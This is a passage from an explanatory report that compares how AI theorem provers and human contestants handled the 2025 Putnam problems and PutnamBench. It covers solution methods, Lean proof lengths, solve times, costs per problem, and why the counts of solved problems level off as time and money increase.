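These four patterns account for 12 orderings. Swapping 1 with 4 and 2 with 3 turns every up into a down and every down into an up, so the four mirror-image patterns have the same counts and account for the other 12. Up-down-up and down-up-down have the most orderings, with five each. For every n, the two alternating patterns have the most orderings.

Intuitively, the latest number tends to be high after a step up, which leaves more room below it than above it, so more orderings continue with a step down. In *Solutions to the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition*, Bhargava, Kedlaya and Ng turn this into a proof by counting the orderings separately for each possible last number.

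The official proof, in MAA's *Putnam 2025 Solutions* (2026), changes a pattern repeatedly, each time increasing the number of orderings that fit it. If a pattern has two equal steps in a row, the proof reverses every step from the second of them onward. MAA gives a rule that converts each ordering with the old pattern into a distinct ordering with the new one, and shows that some orderings with the new pattern are left over. Starting from up-up-up, the reversals give up-down-down and then up-down-up. These three patterns fit 1, 3 and 5 orderings, respectively.

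AxiomProver and Axiom Math's own mathematicians both chose a third approach, which is to cut an ordering into two pieces at its largest or smallest number. The largest number can only be at a peak of the pattern and the smallest only at a valley. A position in the middle is a peak or a valley exactly when the pattern changes direction there, and the two end positions always are one or the other. Call these the allowed positions, and write f(s) for the number of orderings with pattern s. Then

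2 × f(s) = the sum, over every allowed position k, of C(n−1, k−1) × f(left pattern) × f(right pattern).

Here C(n−1, k−1) is the number of ways to choose which numbers go to the left of the cut. The left and right patterns are what remains of s on each side, and f is 1 for a piece with no steps. The factor of 2 arises because every ordering can be cut in two places, at its largest number and at its smallest.

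For n = 4, the formula gives these terms:

| Pattern | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | Sum | f(s) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| up-down-up | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 10 | 5 |
| up-up-down | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 3 |

Up-up-down has no term for k = 2, because the pattern does not change direction there. Its term for k = 4 is also smaller, because the left piece is up-up instead of up-down.

The same comparison works for every n. In an alternating pattern, every position is allowed and both pieces also alternate. If alternating patterns give the largest count for shorter orderings, each term is as large as it can be. Any other pattern has at least one disallowed position, so its sum is smaller. Axiom Math's commentary gives the formula but not this last step. Bhargava and colleagues supply it in a solution they received from the Putnam graders.

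The result is also old. Bhargava and colleagues credit it to Niven and, independently, to de Bruijn, who published it in 1970. The theorem could have been in a language model's training data, so memorization may partly explain how the model found the idea.

### How a few paragraphs became 2,054 lines

The cutting argument relies on a shortcut that people hardly notice. Cutting the ordering 2, 4, 5, 1, 3 at the 5 leaves the pieces 2, 4 and 1, 3, but the formula counts orderings of 1, 2. A person says that only the relative order matters and gives no further proof.

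A Lean proof has to construct the relabeling that turns 2, 4 into 1, 2 and prove that it preserves every step up and down. It must also prove that each choice of numbers for the left side, together with an ordering of each piece, gives exactly one ordering of the original numbers. Otherwise the formula's multiplication might count some orderings twice or miss others.

Keeping track of positions is also difficult. The right-hand piece starts at position k + 1 in the original ordering but at position 1 in its own, so every reference to its pattern has to shift. When k = 1, the left-hand piece is empty, and its pattern would run from step 1 to step −1. In a written proof, it is enough to state that f equals 1 in such cases. In Lean, each case needs its own argument, and because subtraction on the natural numbers gives 1 − 2 = 0, a formula can refer to the wrong step.

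AxiomProver's proof of A5 is its longest in both lines and tactics, the individual instructions in a Lean proof. Axiom Math lists 3,074 tactics for A5 and 1,967 for B5, the next highest. Liu and colleagues report that, without comments and blank lines, AxiomProver's proof of A5 has 1,878 lines and Numina-Lean-Agent's has 3,263.

Both proofs were longer than necessary. MathTensor, an AI system whose developers published Lean proofs of all twelve problems, proved A5 in 857 lines. But the system took 1,326 minutes, more than two and a half times as long as AxiomProver and over half of MathTensor's total for the exam. Its developers do not describe how it works or say which argument it used for A5.

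Writing out a long file therefore probably did not make A5 slow. If formalization was the cause, the time probably went into attempts that Lean rejected.

### Finding the idea or writing the proof

None of these teams reports how much of a prover's time on A5 went to finding an argument and how much to writing it in Lean, and the only evidence is indirect. The clearest test would be to give a prover a complete written proof and measure how much less time it needs.

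AxiomProver's token counts suggest that a larger share of its effort went into writing the proof for A5 than for A6 or B6. It used about 4,400 tokens per line of the finished proof for A5, the lowest figure apart from the odd entry for B4. The highest figures were about 27,000 for A6 and 21,000 for B6, so much more of its output on those two problems did not appear in the final proof. The unused output could have been a search for ideas, but it could also have been Lean code that did not compile.

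In the Rocq run, Claude Opus 4.6 did a lot of work on A5 but did not finish it. *Putnam 2025 Problems in Rocq using Opus 4.6 and Rocq-MCP* reports that the unfinished file has 2,294 lines, more than for any problem the model solved. The model clearly had something to formalize, but the file's length is weak evidence of how close it was to a proof, because one missing lemma can be the entire difficulty.

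Numina-Lean-Agent's case fits either explanation. Hints from GPT-5.2 helped it prove that alternating patterns win, and they may have supplied either a missing idea or a version of the argument that was easier to formalize.

Research on other problems also supports the view that formalization is the obstacle. *Seed-Prover 1.5* compares two systems on Putnam problems from earlier years. DeepSeekMath-V2, which writes informal proofs, got a nearly perfect score on the 2024 exam. AlphaProof proved 56% of the PutnamBench problems in Lean, using about 500 days of chip time per problem, even though those problems are easier on average than the 2024 ones.

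*LEAP* goes further and concludes that mathematical reasoning is not the bottleneck for olympiad-style problems. Its best evidence is that Gemini 3.1 Pro did not solve more of them in Lean when given correct written proofs. On the harder half, the share of individual attempts that succeeded rose only from 0.2% to 0.8%. But the paper also cites results showing that an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, clearly still had trouble finding proofs. Its informal proofs were correct on 55% of the easier half and only 18% of the harder half. Gemini 3.1 Pro also had no chance to correct its Lean code, whereas full provers can correct theirs.

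For A5, then, formalization probably accounts for much of the time, but the evidence is not good enough to give a share.

### A6: hard for people, often quick for machines

A6 defines a sequence by b(0) = 0 and b(n+1) = 2b(n)² + b(n) + 1, so its first terms are 0, 1, 4, 37 and 2,776. Contestants must show that, for every k ≥ 1, b(2ᵏ⁺¹) − 2b(2ᵏ) is divisible by 2²ᵏ⁺² but not by 2²ᵏ⁺³.

For k = 1, this is 2,776 − 8 = 2,768 = 16 × 173, which is divisible by 2 exactly four times, as the problem claims. Checking further cases by hand soon becomes impractical because the number of digits roughly doubles with each term.

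Axiom Math says almost no one at the company could solve the problem. One of its mathematicians recognized a connection to p-adic dynamics, the study of repeatedly applied functions using a notion of size based on divisibility by a prime. He had the right idea but did not finish the proof. AxiomProver completed a proof using power series. The commentary describes its way of differentiating them as clunky and unlike anything a person would write.

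MAA's first solution is more elementary and proves two statements by induction. The first is that terms 2ᵏ places apart differ by a number divisible by 2 exactly k + 1 times. The second compares two consecutive such differences and gives the required result when the first term is 0. The proof uses only arithmetic with remainders, which Lean can check without much extra setup.

This may be why several other provers solved A6 faster than AxiomProver did. Aristotle took 60 minutes, MerLean-Prover 25, and MathTensor 91. AxiomProver took 259 minutes, in a run that may not have been its first, and used 16 million tokens to produce a proof of only 588 lines. If it tried the power series early and never tried the shorter induction, A6 was hard for it partly because of its approach.

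### B4: a simple picture and a late proof

B4 concerns an n-by-n table of whole numbers. Every entry above the diagonal from bottom left to top right is 0. With each step right or down, the entry either stays the same or goes up by 1. Contestants must prove that the average of the nonzero entries is at most (n + 2)/3.

Bhargava and colleagues include a short proof by a user of the Art of Problem Solving forum. Make a second table by reversing the order of the nonzero entries in each row, and a third by doing the same in each column. Then add the three tables. Here is an example for n = 2:

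| | Left column | Right column |
|---|---|---|
| Top row | 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 | 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 |
| Bottom row | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 | 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 |

No entry of the combined table can exceed n + 2, which is 4 here. The three tables contain the same numbers in different places, so three times the original sum is at most n + 2 times the number of nonzero entries in the combined table. Dividing by 3 gives the result.

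One of Axiom Math's mathematicians found a different proof, best explained with a picture, that matches entries on the diagonal with entries equal to 1. AxiomProver's 1,061-line proof works through the rows and columns case by case and uses neither idea. Most of its argument is in four lemmas about how the entries are arranged.

It is unclear why B4 was solved late. Seed-Prover 1.5 solved it in two hours and MathTensor in 49 minutes, its second-fastest time. Aristotle solved it in one of its two published tests. Claude solved it in Rocq, and the researchers put it in the easiest of their four groups.

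Numina-Lean-Agent had more trouble, taking 308 minutes and needing a written proof. This suggests that it mainly lacked a good argument. A prover that happened to start with one could finish quickly, as AxiomProver may have done in its successful run.

### B6: an exponent that keeps growing

B6 asks for the largest number r for which some function g on the positive whole numbers satisfies

g(n + 1) − g(n) ≥ g(g(n))ʳ

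for every n. The values of g must also be positive whole numbers. The answer is 1/4. The function g(n) = n² achieves it, because the left side is then 2n + 1 and the right side is the fourth root of n⁴, which is n.

The difficult part is ruling out anything larger. Suppose g(n) grows at least as fast as nᵇ. Then g(g(n)) grows at least as fast as n to the power b², and the inequality makes each step of g at least about n to the power rb². Adding up the steps gives a new lower bound for g, with exponent rb² + 1 in place of b.

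The exponent b starts at 1 because g must increase by at least 1 each time. If r = 1/4, the exponents are 1, 1.25, 1.39 and so on, never passing 2. If r = 0.3, they pass 2 at the fifth step and reach 17 at the twelfth. They grow without limit for any r above 1/4. A short argument then shows that g grows exponentially, which makes g(g(n)) too large for the inequality to hold.

The constants make this awkward to formalize. Each step of the argument holds only up to a constant factor, which changes from step to step. Bhargava and colleagues write every such constant as an asterisk and warn readers that different asterisks may stand for different numbers. Lean has no such convention, so a formal proof must supply each constant or prove that one exists. MAA writes out a formula for them. The proof also has to convert between whole-number values of g and real exponents.

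AxiomProver used more tokens on B6 than on any other problem, 21 million. B6 was also the second-slowest problem for Numina-Lean-Agent and MathTensor, and one of two that Claude did not solve in Rocq, despite assigning 91 subagents to it. Seed-Prover 1.5 needed only three hours, less than it spent on five of the other problems it solved. MathTensor's proof is 275 lines long and puts everything in a single theorem, while Numina-Lean-Agent's has 1,820 lines.

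### What students found hard

Students do not have to write Lean, so their results are a rough measure of how hard each problem is mathematically. MAA's *2025 Putnam Announcement of Winners* (2026) gives the distribution of scores on each problem for the top 507 participants, about 12% of the total. None of them scored 5 or 6 on any problem, so 7 points is a natural minimum for counting an attempt as a solution with small flaws rather than as unsuccessful.

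The table starts with the problem that the fewest of these students solved. For the two provers, rank 1 is the problem solved fastest and rank 12 the slowest. A rank of 1.5 marks a tie for first place.

| Problem | Students with 7 or more points | Students who handed in nothing | AxiomProver rank | Numina-Lean-Agent rank | MathTensor minutes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A4 | 10 | 399 | 3 | 9 | 87 |
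| A6 (late) | 10 | 455 | 8 | 6 | 91 |
| B5 | 23 | 400 | 10 | 5 | 161 |
| A5 (late) | 24 | 314 | 12 | 12 | 1,326 |
| B6 (late) | 26 | 382 | 11 | 11 | 242 |
| B4 (late) | 43 | 236 | 5 | 10 | 49 |
| A3 | 144 | 177 | 6 | 3 | 62 |
| B2 | 291 | 64 | 2 | 8 | 183 |
| A2 | 296 | 30 | 7 | 1.5 | 26 |
| B3 | 387 | 49 | 1 | 1.5 | 50 |
| A1 | 447 | 16 | 4 | 7 | 100 |
| B1 | 471 | 6 | 9 | 4 | 216 |

All four late problems are among the six that students found hardest, and a large gap separates those six from the rest. Four problems picked at random from the twelve would all be among those six only about 3% of the time. This is better evidence than AxiomProver's listed minutes that the late problems were harder, because those minutes may leave out failed attempts.

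The other two problems in the group are A4 and B5, which AxiomProver solved by the deadline. Only ten of these students solved A4. The students had to find the answer, 3, themselves, whereas the Lean statement may have given it to the provers.

B1, the geometry problem about red and green points, was the easiest problem for students, but Seed-Prover 1.5 took nine hours to solve it. B1 is the best example of a problem that was much harder for machines than for people.

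All these provers took longest on A5, but it was not the hardest problem for students, which again suggests that Lean added to its difficulty. The student results are not clear evidence of this, though, because only 24 of the 193 students who handed in something on A5 solved it, and 140 scored zero. Only A4 had a lower success rate among the students who attempted it. The answer to A5 is easy to guess, which may have led students to try proofs that didn't work.

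A6 was the last problem of the morning, and 455 students left it blank, perhaps because many had run out of time. Of the 52 who tried it, ten succeeded, a better rate than on A5.

### Do provers agree on which problems are hard?

A rank correlation measures how closely two provers agree on the order of the problems from fastest to slowest, ignoring the sizes of the time gaps. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse order.

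The correlation between AxiomProver's and Numina-Lean-Agent's solving times is 0.30 over all twelve problems. It falls to −0.21 without A5 and B6, the two slowest problems for both systems. With so few problems, either figure could easily be due to chance.

The result also depends on what AxiomProver's minutes measure. By those minutes, B4 is its fifth-fastest problem, even though AxiomProver solved it after the deadline. Ranking all four late problems as slower than the eight solved in time raises the correlation from 0.30 to 0.51. With A5 and B6 excluded, the same change raises it from −0.21 to 0.15.

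Most other pairs of provers agree more closely. Six provers have usable times: AxiomProver, Seed-Prover 1.5, Numina-Lean-Agent, MerLean-Prover, LEAP and MathTensor. If A5 is counted as Seed-Prover's slowest problem, the correlations for the fifteen possible pairs range from 0.28 to 0.77 and average 0.52. Without A5 and B6, the average is 0.26, so about half of the apparent agreement comes from those two problems.

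The provers' results match the student ranking even less closely. The correlation is 0.48 for Numina-Lean-Agent, 0.31 for AxiomProver and almost exactly zero for MerLean-Prover, which was very quick on A6 and slow on B1.

All of these figures depend partly on luck. MerLean-Prover's times on a single theorem varied by a factor of three between runs, so the order of the problems by solving time would probably differ even between two runs of the same prover on the whole exam. Differences in proof language and scheduling can matter even more. None of the six provers needed more than 70 minutes for B3, but the Rocq run produced its proof after 15 hours, including pauses and time spent on other problems.

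Each prover's slowest four problems show which ones were consistently difficult:

| Prover | Slowest problems, starting with the slowest |
|---|---|
| AxiomProver | A5, B6, B5, B1 |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | A5 (unsolved), B1, B2, then A4, A6 and B5 tied |
| Numina-Lean-Agent | A5, B6, B4, A4 |
| MerLean-Prover | A5, B1, B6, B2 |
| LEAP | A5, B1, B6, A6 |
| MathTensor | A5, B6, B1, B2 |

A5 was the slowest problem for all six Lean provers, and the only one that was hard for all of them. B6 was among the slowest four for every prover except Seed-Prover 1.5. B1 was also among the slowest four for five provers, a larger number than for A6 or B4, although AxiomProver solved it before the deadline. A6 and B4 count as late problems mainly because of how AxiomProver's attempts went.

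## PutnamBench: how the count rises with hours and dollars

Twelve problems are too few to show how a prover's success depends on time or money, because one lucky run on A5 or B6 can change the apparent trend. PutnamBench, a collection of 672 past Putnam problems in Lean, is large enough to plot a curve. ByteDance, Logical Intelligence and the Meta team behind h1 have published results on it at several levels of spending.

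*PutnamBench* (2024) introduced the collection with 640 problems. By late 2025 the collection had 660, from exams between 1962 and 2024, and the maintainers added the twelve from the 2025 exam that December. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *PutnamBench* project page, about 60% of Putnam problems ask for an answer as well as a proof, and the collection keeps those answers separate from the theorems.

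In 2024, the systems the researchers tried together proved fewer than 1% of the problems. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released that year, proved one in Lean when allowed ten attempts at each. That problem, from 1988, asks for a way to write any composite number ab as xy + xz + yz + 1, where x, y and z are positive integers. Choosing x = a − 1, y = b − 1 and z = 1 works, and Lean's automatic procedures complete the proof.

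Most of these problems are decades old and have published solutions that may be in a language model's training data, so PutnamBench is probably easier for the model than a new exam of the same difficulty.

### Seed-Prover 1.5: 580 problems and a 53-hour tail

ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5, which splits a theorem into lemmas and proves them separately, solved 580 of the 660 problems, or 88%. It could use up to 10 H20 chip-days per problem.

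*Seed-Prover 1.5* plots the number of problems solved against the computing budget, which covers both the width and the depth of the search. The rise is log-linear, so each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of problems. A second chart shows how many problems the system solved in each hour of search. It found most of its solutions in the first few hours and a few as late as the 53rd.

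The two charts can describe the same run, even though the first looks like steady progress and the second like progress running out. Suppose each doubling of the time adds 50 problems. The system then solves 50 problems between hours 1 and 2, another 50 between hours 2 and 4, and another 50 between hours 26 and 52. Its rate falls from 50 problems an hour in the first of these periods to about two an hour in the last, although each doubling still adds 50.

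The line cannot stay straight forever because the collection is finite. At 50 problems per doubling, the 80 that Seed-Prover 1.5 left unsolved would run out in less than two more doublings.

ByteDance restarted searches that reached the depth limit, so some late solutions may have come from a restarted search rather than one long run. A proof found in hour 40, for example, may have come from a better outline on the second try. ByteDance does not report how many solutions came after a restart.

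The 53 hours also depend on how many chips ByteDance used. A run that spread its whole allowance of ten chip-days (240 chip-hours) over 53 hours would have used an average of only four or five chips. Using up the larger 2025 exam allowance in nine hours would take about 107 chips. With that many, the same 240 chip-hours of work would take a little over two hours, if the system could split it among them all.

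Some of the 80 failures may have been unavoidable because of faulty problem statements. Joseph Myers raised this possibility in Zheng's thread. Zheng Yuan of ByteDance replied that a language model used to check translations had flagged some statements in the current version as faulty, but that the team had done little manual checking of them.

### Aleph Prover: raising the limit on what is left

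Logical Intelligence ran its prover, Aleph, on the whole collection with a spending limit of $100 per problem, then ran it again with higher limits on the problems it had failed to solve. The second run also included the twelve problems from the 2025 exam.

| Run | Limit per problem | Problems tried | Solved | Share solved | Total solved | Average time per proof |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
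| November 2025 | $100 | 660 | 500 | 76% | 500 | 2 h 48 min |
| December 2025 | $300 | 172 | 137 | 80% | 637 | 13 h 34 min |
| January 2026 | $1,000 | 35 | 31 | 89% | 668 | 25 h 56 min |
| August 2026 | $500 more | 4 | 4 | 100% | 672 | not given |

The longest proof took 69.5 hours. Over all 672 problems, Logical Intelligence reports an average cost of $73.98 and a maximum of $1,468.74, including failed attempts.

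Logical Intelligence submitted the second run's results on 15 December, nine days after the 2025 exam. Its explanation of the costs suggests that the 137 solved problems included all twelve from that exam. If so, Aleph had proved A5 before ByteDance announced that Seed-Prover 1.5 had failed to. Logical Intelligence gives no separate times for the twelve.

After each roughly threefold increase in the limit, Aleph solved at least three quarters of the remaining problems. The easiest ones were mostly gone by then, since each rerun contained only earlier failures and a few new problems. Aleph therefore did not appear to be running out of problems it could solve. If it had been able to solve only 640 at any price, it would have solved 3 of the 35 in January, but it solved 31.

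The average cost per proof rose as Aleph solved more problems. The first 500 proofs cost an average of $23 each, the next 137 cost $168 and the next 31 cost $349. But the later averages include the cost of Aleph's earlier failed attempts at the same problems. According to Logical Intelligence, the cost of a problem first solved in the third run includes $100 from the first run and $300 from the second, unless the company had corrected the problem's Lean statement.

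Of the 31 problems solved in January, 12 had corrected statements and 19 did not. The $10,833 total includes $400 in earlier charges for each of those 19, or $7,600. That leaves about $3,200 for the third run itself, an average of $104 per proof. The average would be somewhat higher if some of the 19 came from the 2025 exam, which was not in the first run. Even then, most of the 31 proofs must have cost less than $300 in new spending, the amount that had not been enough in December.

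The December run shows the same pattern. Excluding the earlier charges, its 137 proofs cost an average of $78 to $87 each, depending on how many were for 2025 problems. That is below the previous run's $100 limit. Some proofs certainly needed the higher limit, since the most expensive cost $377 in all, but many did not, so something besides the limit must have changed.

### What changed between Aleph's runs

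The choice of models changed between the runs. A press release about the first run, quoted by a forum user in Jiang's 2025 thread *Aleph Prover by Logical Intelligence*, described Aleph as an internal tool built on a large language model but did not name the model. For the second run, Logical Intelligence adjusted Aleph to favor more expensive models, because the higher limit allowed better use of them. According to its announcement of the 668 proofs, the company paired Aleph with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, after the first run ended.

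The August run came more than seven months after the January one. Logical Intelligence does not say which models it used for the last four problems, but much stronger ones were available by then.

Outsiders cannot tell whether Aleph changed too. The company describes a loop in which language models break a problem into parts, try to prove each in Lean, and revise the plan based on which parts succeed. In *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026) point out that no public paper or technical report describes the design in detail.

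Luck also raises the count when a team reruns only its failures. If Aleph had a 50% chance of solving a problem for under $100 and failed the first time, it would still have a 50% chance on a second attempt at the same limit. To separate the effects of luck, new models and more money, Logical Intelligence could have rerun the 160 failures at $100 with the new models before raising the limit, but it does not report doing so.

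### Problems that were hard because the statement was wrong

Some of the problems left after the first run had faulty Lean statements. By January 2026, Aleph had corrected 27 of them, 15 in the second run and 12 in the third, and the total reached 28 by August. Aleph could find these mistakes because it had the English problem to compare with the Lean version. A prover that receives only the Lean statement may keep trying to prove something false.

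ByteDance's instructions to its own checking model describe one way this happens. Lean assigns the value 0 to an infinite sum that does not converge. If a translator omits the requirement that the sum converges, a theorem that the sum is at least some positive number can become false, even though the original problem is correct.

Logical Intelligence counted 500 successes in the first run and later explained that it had left out every problem whose statement Aleph had changed. It had also set aside Aleph's earlier attempts at the 12 problems corrected in the third run. Aleph may have proved corrected versions of some of them at the first attempt, for less than $100. The totals count these problems as successes at $300 or $1,000, but Aleph may not have needed the higher limit.

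The company's announcement of the 668 proofs mentions counterexamples to 15 statements, but its report on the same run counts 27 corrections. Either the other 12 statements needed correction even though they weren't false, or the announcement used the figure from the previous run.

Removing the 28 corrected problems from every run makes the comparison fairer. This assumes that the last correction was to one of the final four problems and that none of the 28 came from the 2025 exam.

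| Limit per problem | Problems tried | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| $100 | 632 | 500 | 79% |
| $300 | 144 | 122 | 85% |
| $1,000 | 22 | 19 | 86% |
| $500 more | 3 | 3 | 100% |

The share solved now rises only slightly between the first run and the third, and the last row is too small to mean much. Faulty statements therefore explain part of the earlier increase, but not why the share did not drop as the problems got harder.

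h1 ran into the same trouble at the end of the collection. With GPT-5.5, it solved 670 of the 672 problems in a single run each. The exceptions were A5 from 2013 and A6 from 2021. The maintainers then corrected the 2013 statement, and Moalla and colleagues made eight new attempts at each problem. Seven succeeded on the 2013 problem, so the faulty statement had probably been the main obstacle. Only one succeeded on the 2021 problem.

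The 2021 problem seems to be difficult for this model, and a success rate of one in eight would make the original failure unsurprising. Moalla and colleagues estimate that the extra attempts at the two problems would have cost $5,839 even if each group had stopped once its cheapest success was complete. The entire original run on 672 problems cost about $6,160. Most of the extra money presumably went to the 2021 problem, so a single problem can cost nearly as much as several hundred others.

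### Newer models move the whole curve

h1's results avoid the main weakness of Aleph's, because Moalla and colleagues can draw a curve from one run without changing the model. They record what each problem had cost when Lean accepted its proof. They then work out how many problems the run would have solved if it had stopped at, for example, $5 per problem, and what it would have cost on average, including failures. Repeating this for every possible limit gives the curve.

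| System | Problems solved and average cost per problem |
|---|---|
| Aleph, 2025–26 | 500 at $23, 637 at $54, 668 at $68, 672 at $74 |
| h1 with DeepSeek V4 Flash | 467 at $0.40, 508 at $0.46, 554 at $0.69, 598 at $1.08 |
| h1 with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 642 at $6.32, 656 at $7.14, 670 at $11.44 |
| h1 with GPT-5.5 | 588 at $5.28, 642 at $6.63, 670 at $9.17 |

Aleph's first three average costs cover only the problems it solved, so they understate what it spent per problem. Adding $100 for each of the 160 failures in its first run would raise that run's average from $23 to about $42 per problem.

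Returns diminish along each of h1's curves. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap open model, going from 467 to 508 problems cost about $1 per additional proof, and the last 44 proofs cost about $6 each. With GPT-5.5, going from 588 to 642 cost about $17 per additional proof, and going from 642 to 670 cost about $61 per additional proof.

But better systems can now solve many problems that had seemed to need a large budget for much less, so the expensive end of the curve begins much later. At its $100 limit in November 2025, Aleph left 160 of 660 problems unsolved. The whole GPT-5.5 run cost about $6,160, so at most 61 of its 672 problems can have cost more than $100. h1 found about 640 solutions at between $6 and $7 per problem, roughly an eighth of Aleph's figure.

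Part of that difference comes from the harness. Humanfia, another simple program that keeps sending a model back to an unfinished proof, also solved 670 problems with GPT-5.5, but it cost $44.60 per problem, almost five times as much as h1.

Comparisons within h1 better isolate the effect of the model. On a sample of 100 PutnamBench problems, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 61 with a limit of $20 per problem. Opus 4.8, which costs the same per token, solved 99, although its limit may have been higher. Gemini 3 Flash solved 69 at an average of $9.00 per problem, while the larger and newer Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 99 at an average of $5.34. The newer models' training data may also have included more of the solutions.

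The cheapest model depends on how many problems are solved. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 642 problems for slightly less than GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.5 reached 670 for less. On the sample of 100 problems, the small model Leanstral 1.5 was the cheapest for solving up to 72, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was the cheapest beyond that.

### Why extra attempts stop helping

How quickly a curve flattens depends partly on what information a system keeps from its failed attempts. Moalla and colleagues also ran DeepSeek V4 Flash without the summaries that h1 normally provides after each failed round.

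| Problems solved | Average cost with summaries | Average cost without summaries |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 467 | $0.40 | $0.57 |
| 508 | $0.46 | $0.78 |
| 554 | $0.69 | $1.96 |
| 598 | $1.08 | not reached |

Leaving out the summaries raised the cost by about 40% on the easier problems and had nearly tripled it by 554 problems, where the run ended. With the summaries, the model could solve another 44 problems, so someone who saw only the curve without them might wrongly conclude that it was close to its limit.

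Requena and colleagues found something similar with Claude Opus 4.5 on the same kind of sample. Letting the model correct its proof using Lean's errors helped more than any other feature they added. But when it could see only its latest attempt, each further round helped less, partly because it repeated old mistakes. When it kept its own notes, it proved 7% more theorems on average than when it saw its last five attempts, at a 20% lower total cost.

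Longer reasoning before each attempt can also be more cost-effective than more attempts. Requena and colleagues found that raising Opus 4.5's reasoning allowance from 10,000 to 32,000 tokens helped as much as doubling the number of rounds and cost less. In h1, raising Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning effort from low to high increased the number of sample problems solved from 89 to 99 out of 100. It also cut the average cost from $20.63 to $5.34, because the model needed far fewer tries to get its Lean code accepted.

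## What the solve times say about returns to more time

AxiomProver proved eight problems by the deadline and the other four over several days, so its count rose quickly and then flattened. The other provers' counts followed much the same curve. A prover would produce such a curve if it got less out of each further hour on a problem, or if it kept working equally well but finished the easy problems first.

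### One rule for every system

The table compares the systems by the number of problems each one solved within five time limits, using the solve times given in earlier sections. The 180-minute limit matches one student session, and the 360-minute limit matches both. AxiomProver's times come from Axiom Math.

| System | 45 min | 90 min | 180 min | 360 min | 720 min | No limit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
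| Aristotle | 4 | 6 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| AxiomProver | 1 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| Numina-Lean-Agent | 3 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| MathTensor | 1 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 11 | 12 |
| MerLean-Prover | 7 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| LEAP | 3 | 9 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

AxiomProver's count of solved problems falls from eight to six under the three-hour rule and rises to ten under the six-hour rule. The ranking also depends on the limit, with Aristotle three problems ahead of AxiomProver at three hours and one behind at six.

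Some scores depend on a few minutes. Liu and colleagues give 180 minutes instead of 185 for AxiomProver's A2, which would raise its three-hour score to seven. Aristotle has two times of exactly 180 minutes. *Seed-Prover 1.5* gives three hours for B6 and six hours for B2, and both figures look rounded. Aristotle and Seed-Prover would score lower if their true times were slightly longer.

Conditions still differ under the rule. It allows 180 minutes per problem, or 36 hours for the whole exam, while a student has six hours. Seed-Prover 1.5 could use many chips at once, but Numina-Lean-Agent worked almost entirely in sequence. MerLean-Prover used a model released after the solutions were published.

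Pooling all 84 pairs of system and problem (seven systems, twelve problems) gives a rough picture of how the chance of a solution changes over time. The last column shows the constant hourly chance of a solution that would produce the number of solutions in that row.

| Period | Pairs still unsolved at the start | Solved in the period | Chance of a solution per hour |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0–45 min | 84 | 21 | 32% |
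| 45–90 min | 63 | 20 | 40% |
| 90–180 min | 43 | 20 | 34% |
| 180–360 min | 23 | 13 | 24% |
| 360–720 min | 10 | 4 | 8% |

After six hours, the hourly chance of a solve is about a fifth of its peak, but the mix of problems has also changed. A5 makes up one twelfth of the pairs at the start and half of the ten that remain after six hours. The last row is also the least reliable, because it depends on the assumption that Aristotle and Seed-Prover 1.5 worked for the full twelve hours on the problems they never solved.

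### How a count can flatten without any loss of productivity

Suppose a prover has the same chance of solving a given problem in every short stretch of time, however long it has already worked. Call this chance per hour the solve rate, r. Divide t hours into n equal pieces. The probability of failing in all of them is (1 − rt/n)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−rt) as the pieces get shorter. The probability of success by time t is therefore 1 − e^(−rt), and the expected number of solved problems is the sum of these probabilities:

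N(t) = Σ (1 − e^(−rᵢt)), where rᵢ is the solve rate for problem i.

A fast problem with a solve rate of 1 per hour would take one hour on average, and a slow problem with a rate of 0.05 per hour would take twenty.

| Hours on each problem | Chance of having solved the fast one | Chance of having solved the slow one | Expected count |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 63% | 5% | 0.68 |
| 2 | 86% | 10% | 0.96 |
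| 4 | 98% | 18% | 1.16 |
| 8 | over 99% | 33% | 1.33 |
| 16 | over 99% | 55% | 1.55 |
| 32 | over 99% | 80% | 1.80 |

The first hour adds 0.68 to the expected number of solved problems, and the eighth adds 0.035, about a twentieth as much. The gain shrinks because the fast problem has almost certainly been solved by then. If the slow problem is still unsolved, the prover has the same 4.9% chance of solving it in the eighth hour as in the first.

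With more problems, the same effect can produce a log-linear curve. Suppose twelve problems have average solve times spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from six minutes to 100 hours. This thousandfold range contains about ten doublings, so each doubling of the time adds roughly 12/10, or 1.2, solved problems on average. Away from the ends of the range, the more precise figure is 12 × ln 2 / ln 1000 ≈ 1.20.

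| Hours on each problem | Expected count | Gain from the last doubling | Gain per added hour |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5.0 | | |
| 2 | 6.2 | 1.2 | 1.19 |
| 4 | 7.3 | 1.2 | 0.58 |
| 8 | 8.5 | 1.1 | 0.28 |
| 16 | 9.6 | 1.1 | 0.13 |
| 32 | 10.5 | 1.0 | 0.06 |
| 64 | 11.3 | 0.8 | 0.02 |

From the first row to the last, the gain per hour falls about fiftyfold, although no problem's solve rate changes. Seed-Prover 1.5's log-linear curve on PutnamBench could have arisen this way.

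Constant solve rates would also limit how quickly the number of solved problems can rise. If a problem's solve rate is a constant r, doubling the time from t to 2t raises the chance of having solved it by e^(−rt) − e^(−2rt), which is never more than a quarter. With twelve problems, a doubling would therefore add at most three on average. LEAP gained six between 45 and 90 minutes, and AxiomProver gained four in each of two successive doublings. Luck could explain any one of these jumps, but together they are weak evidence that a prover's solve rate is low in the first minutes and rises later in the run.

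### Why one run per problem is not enough

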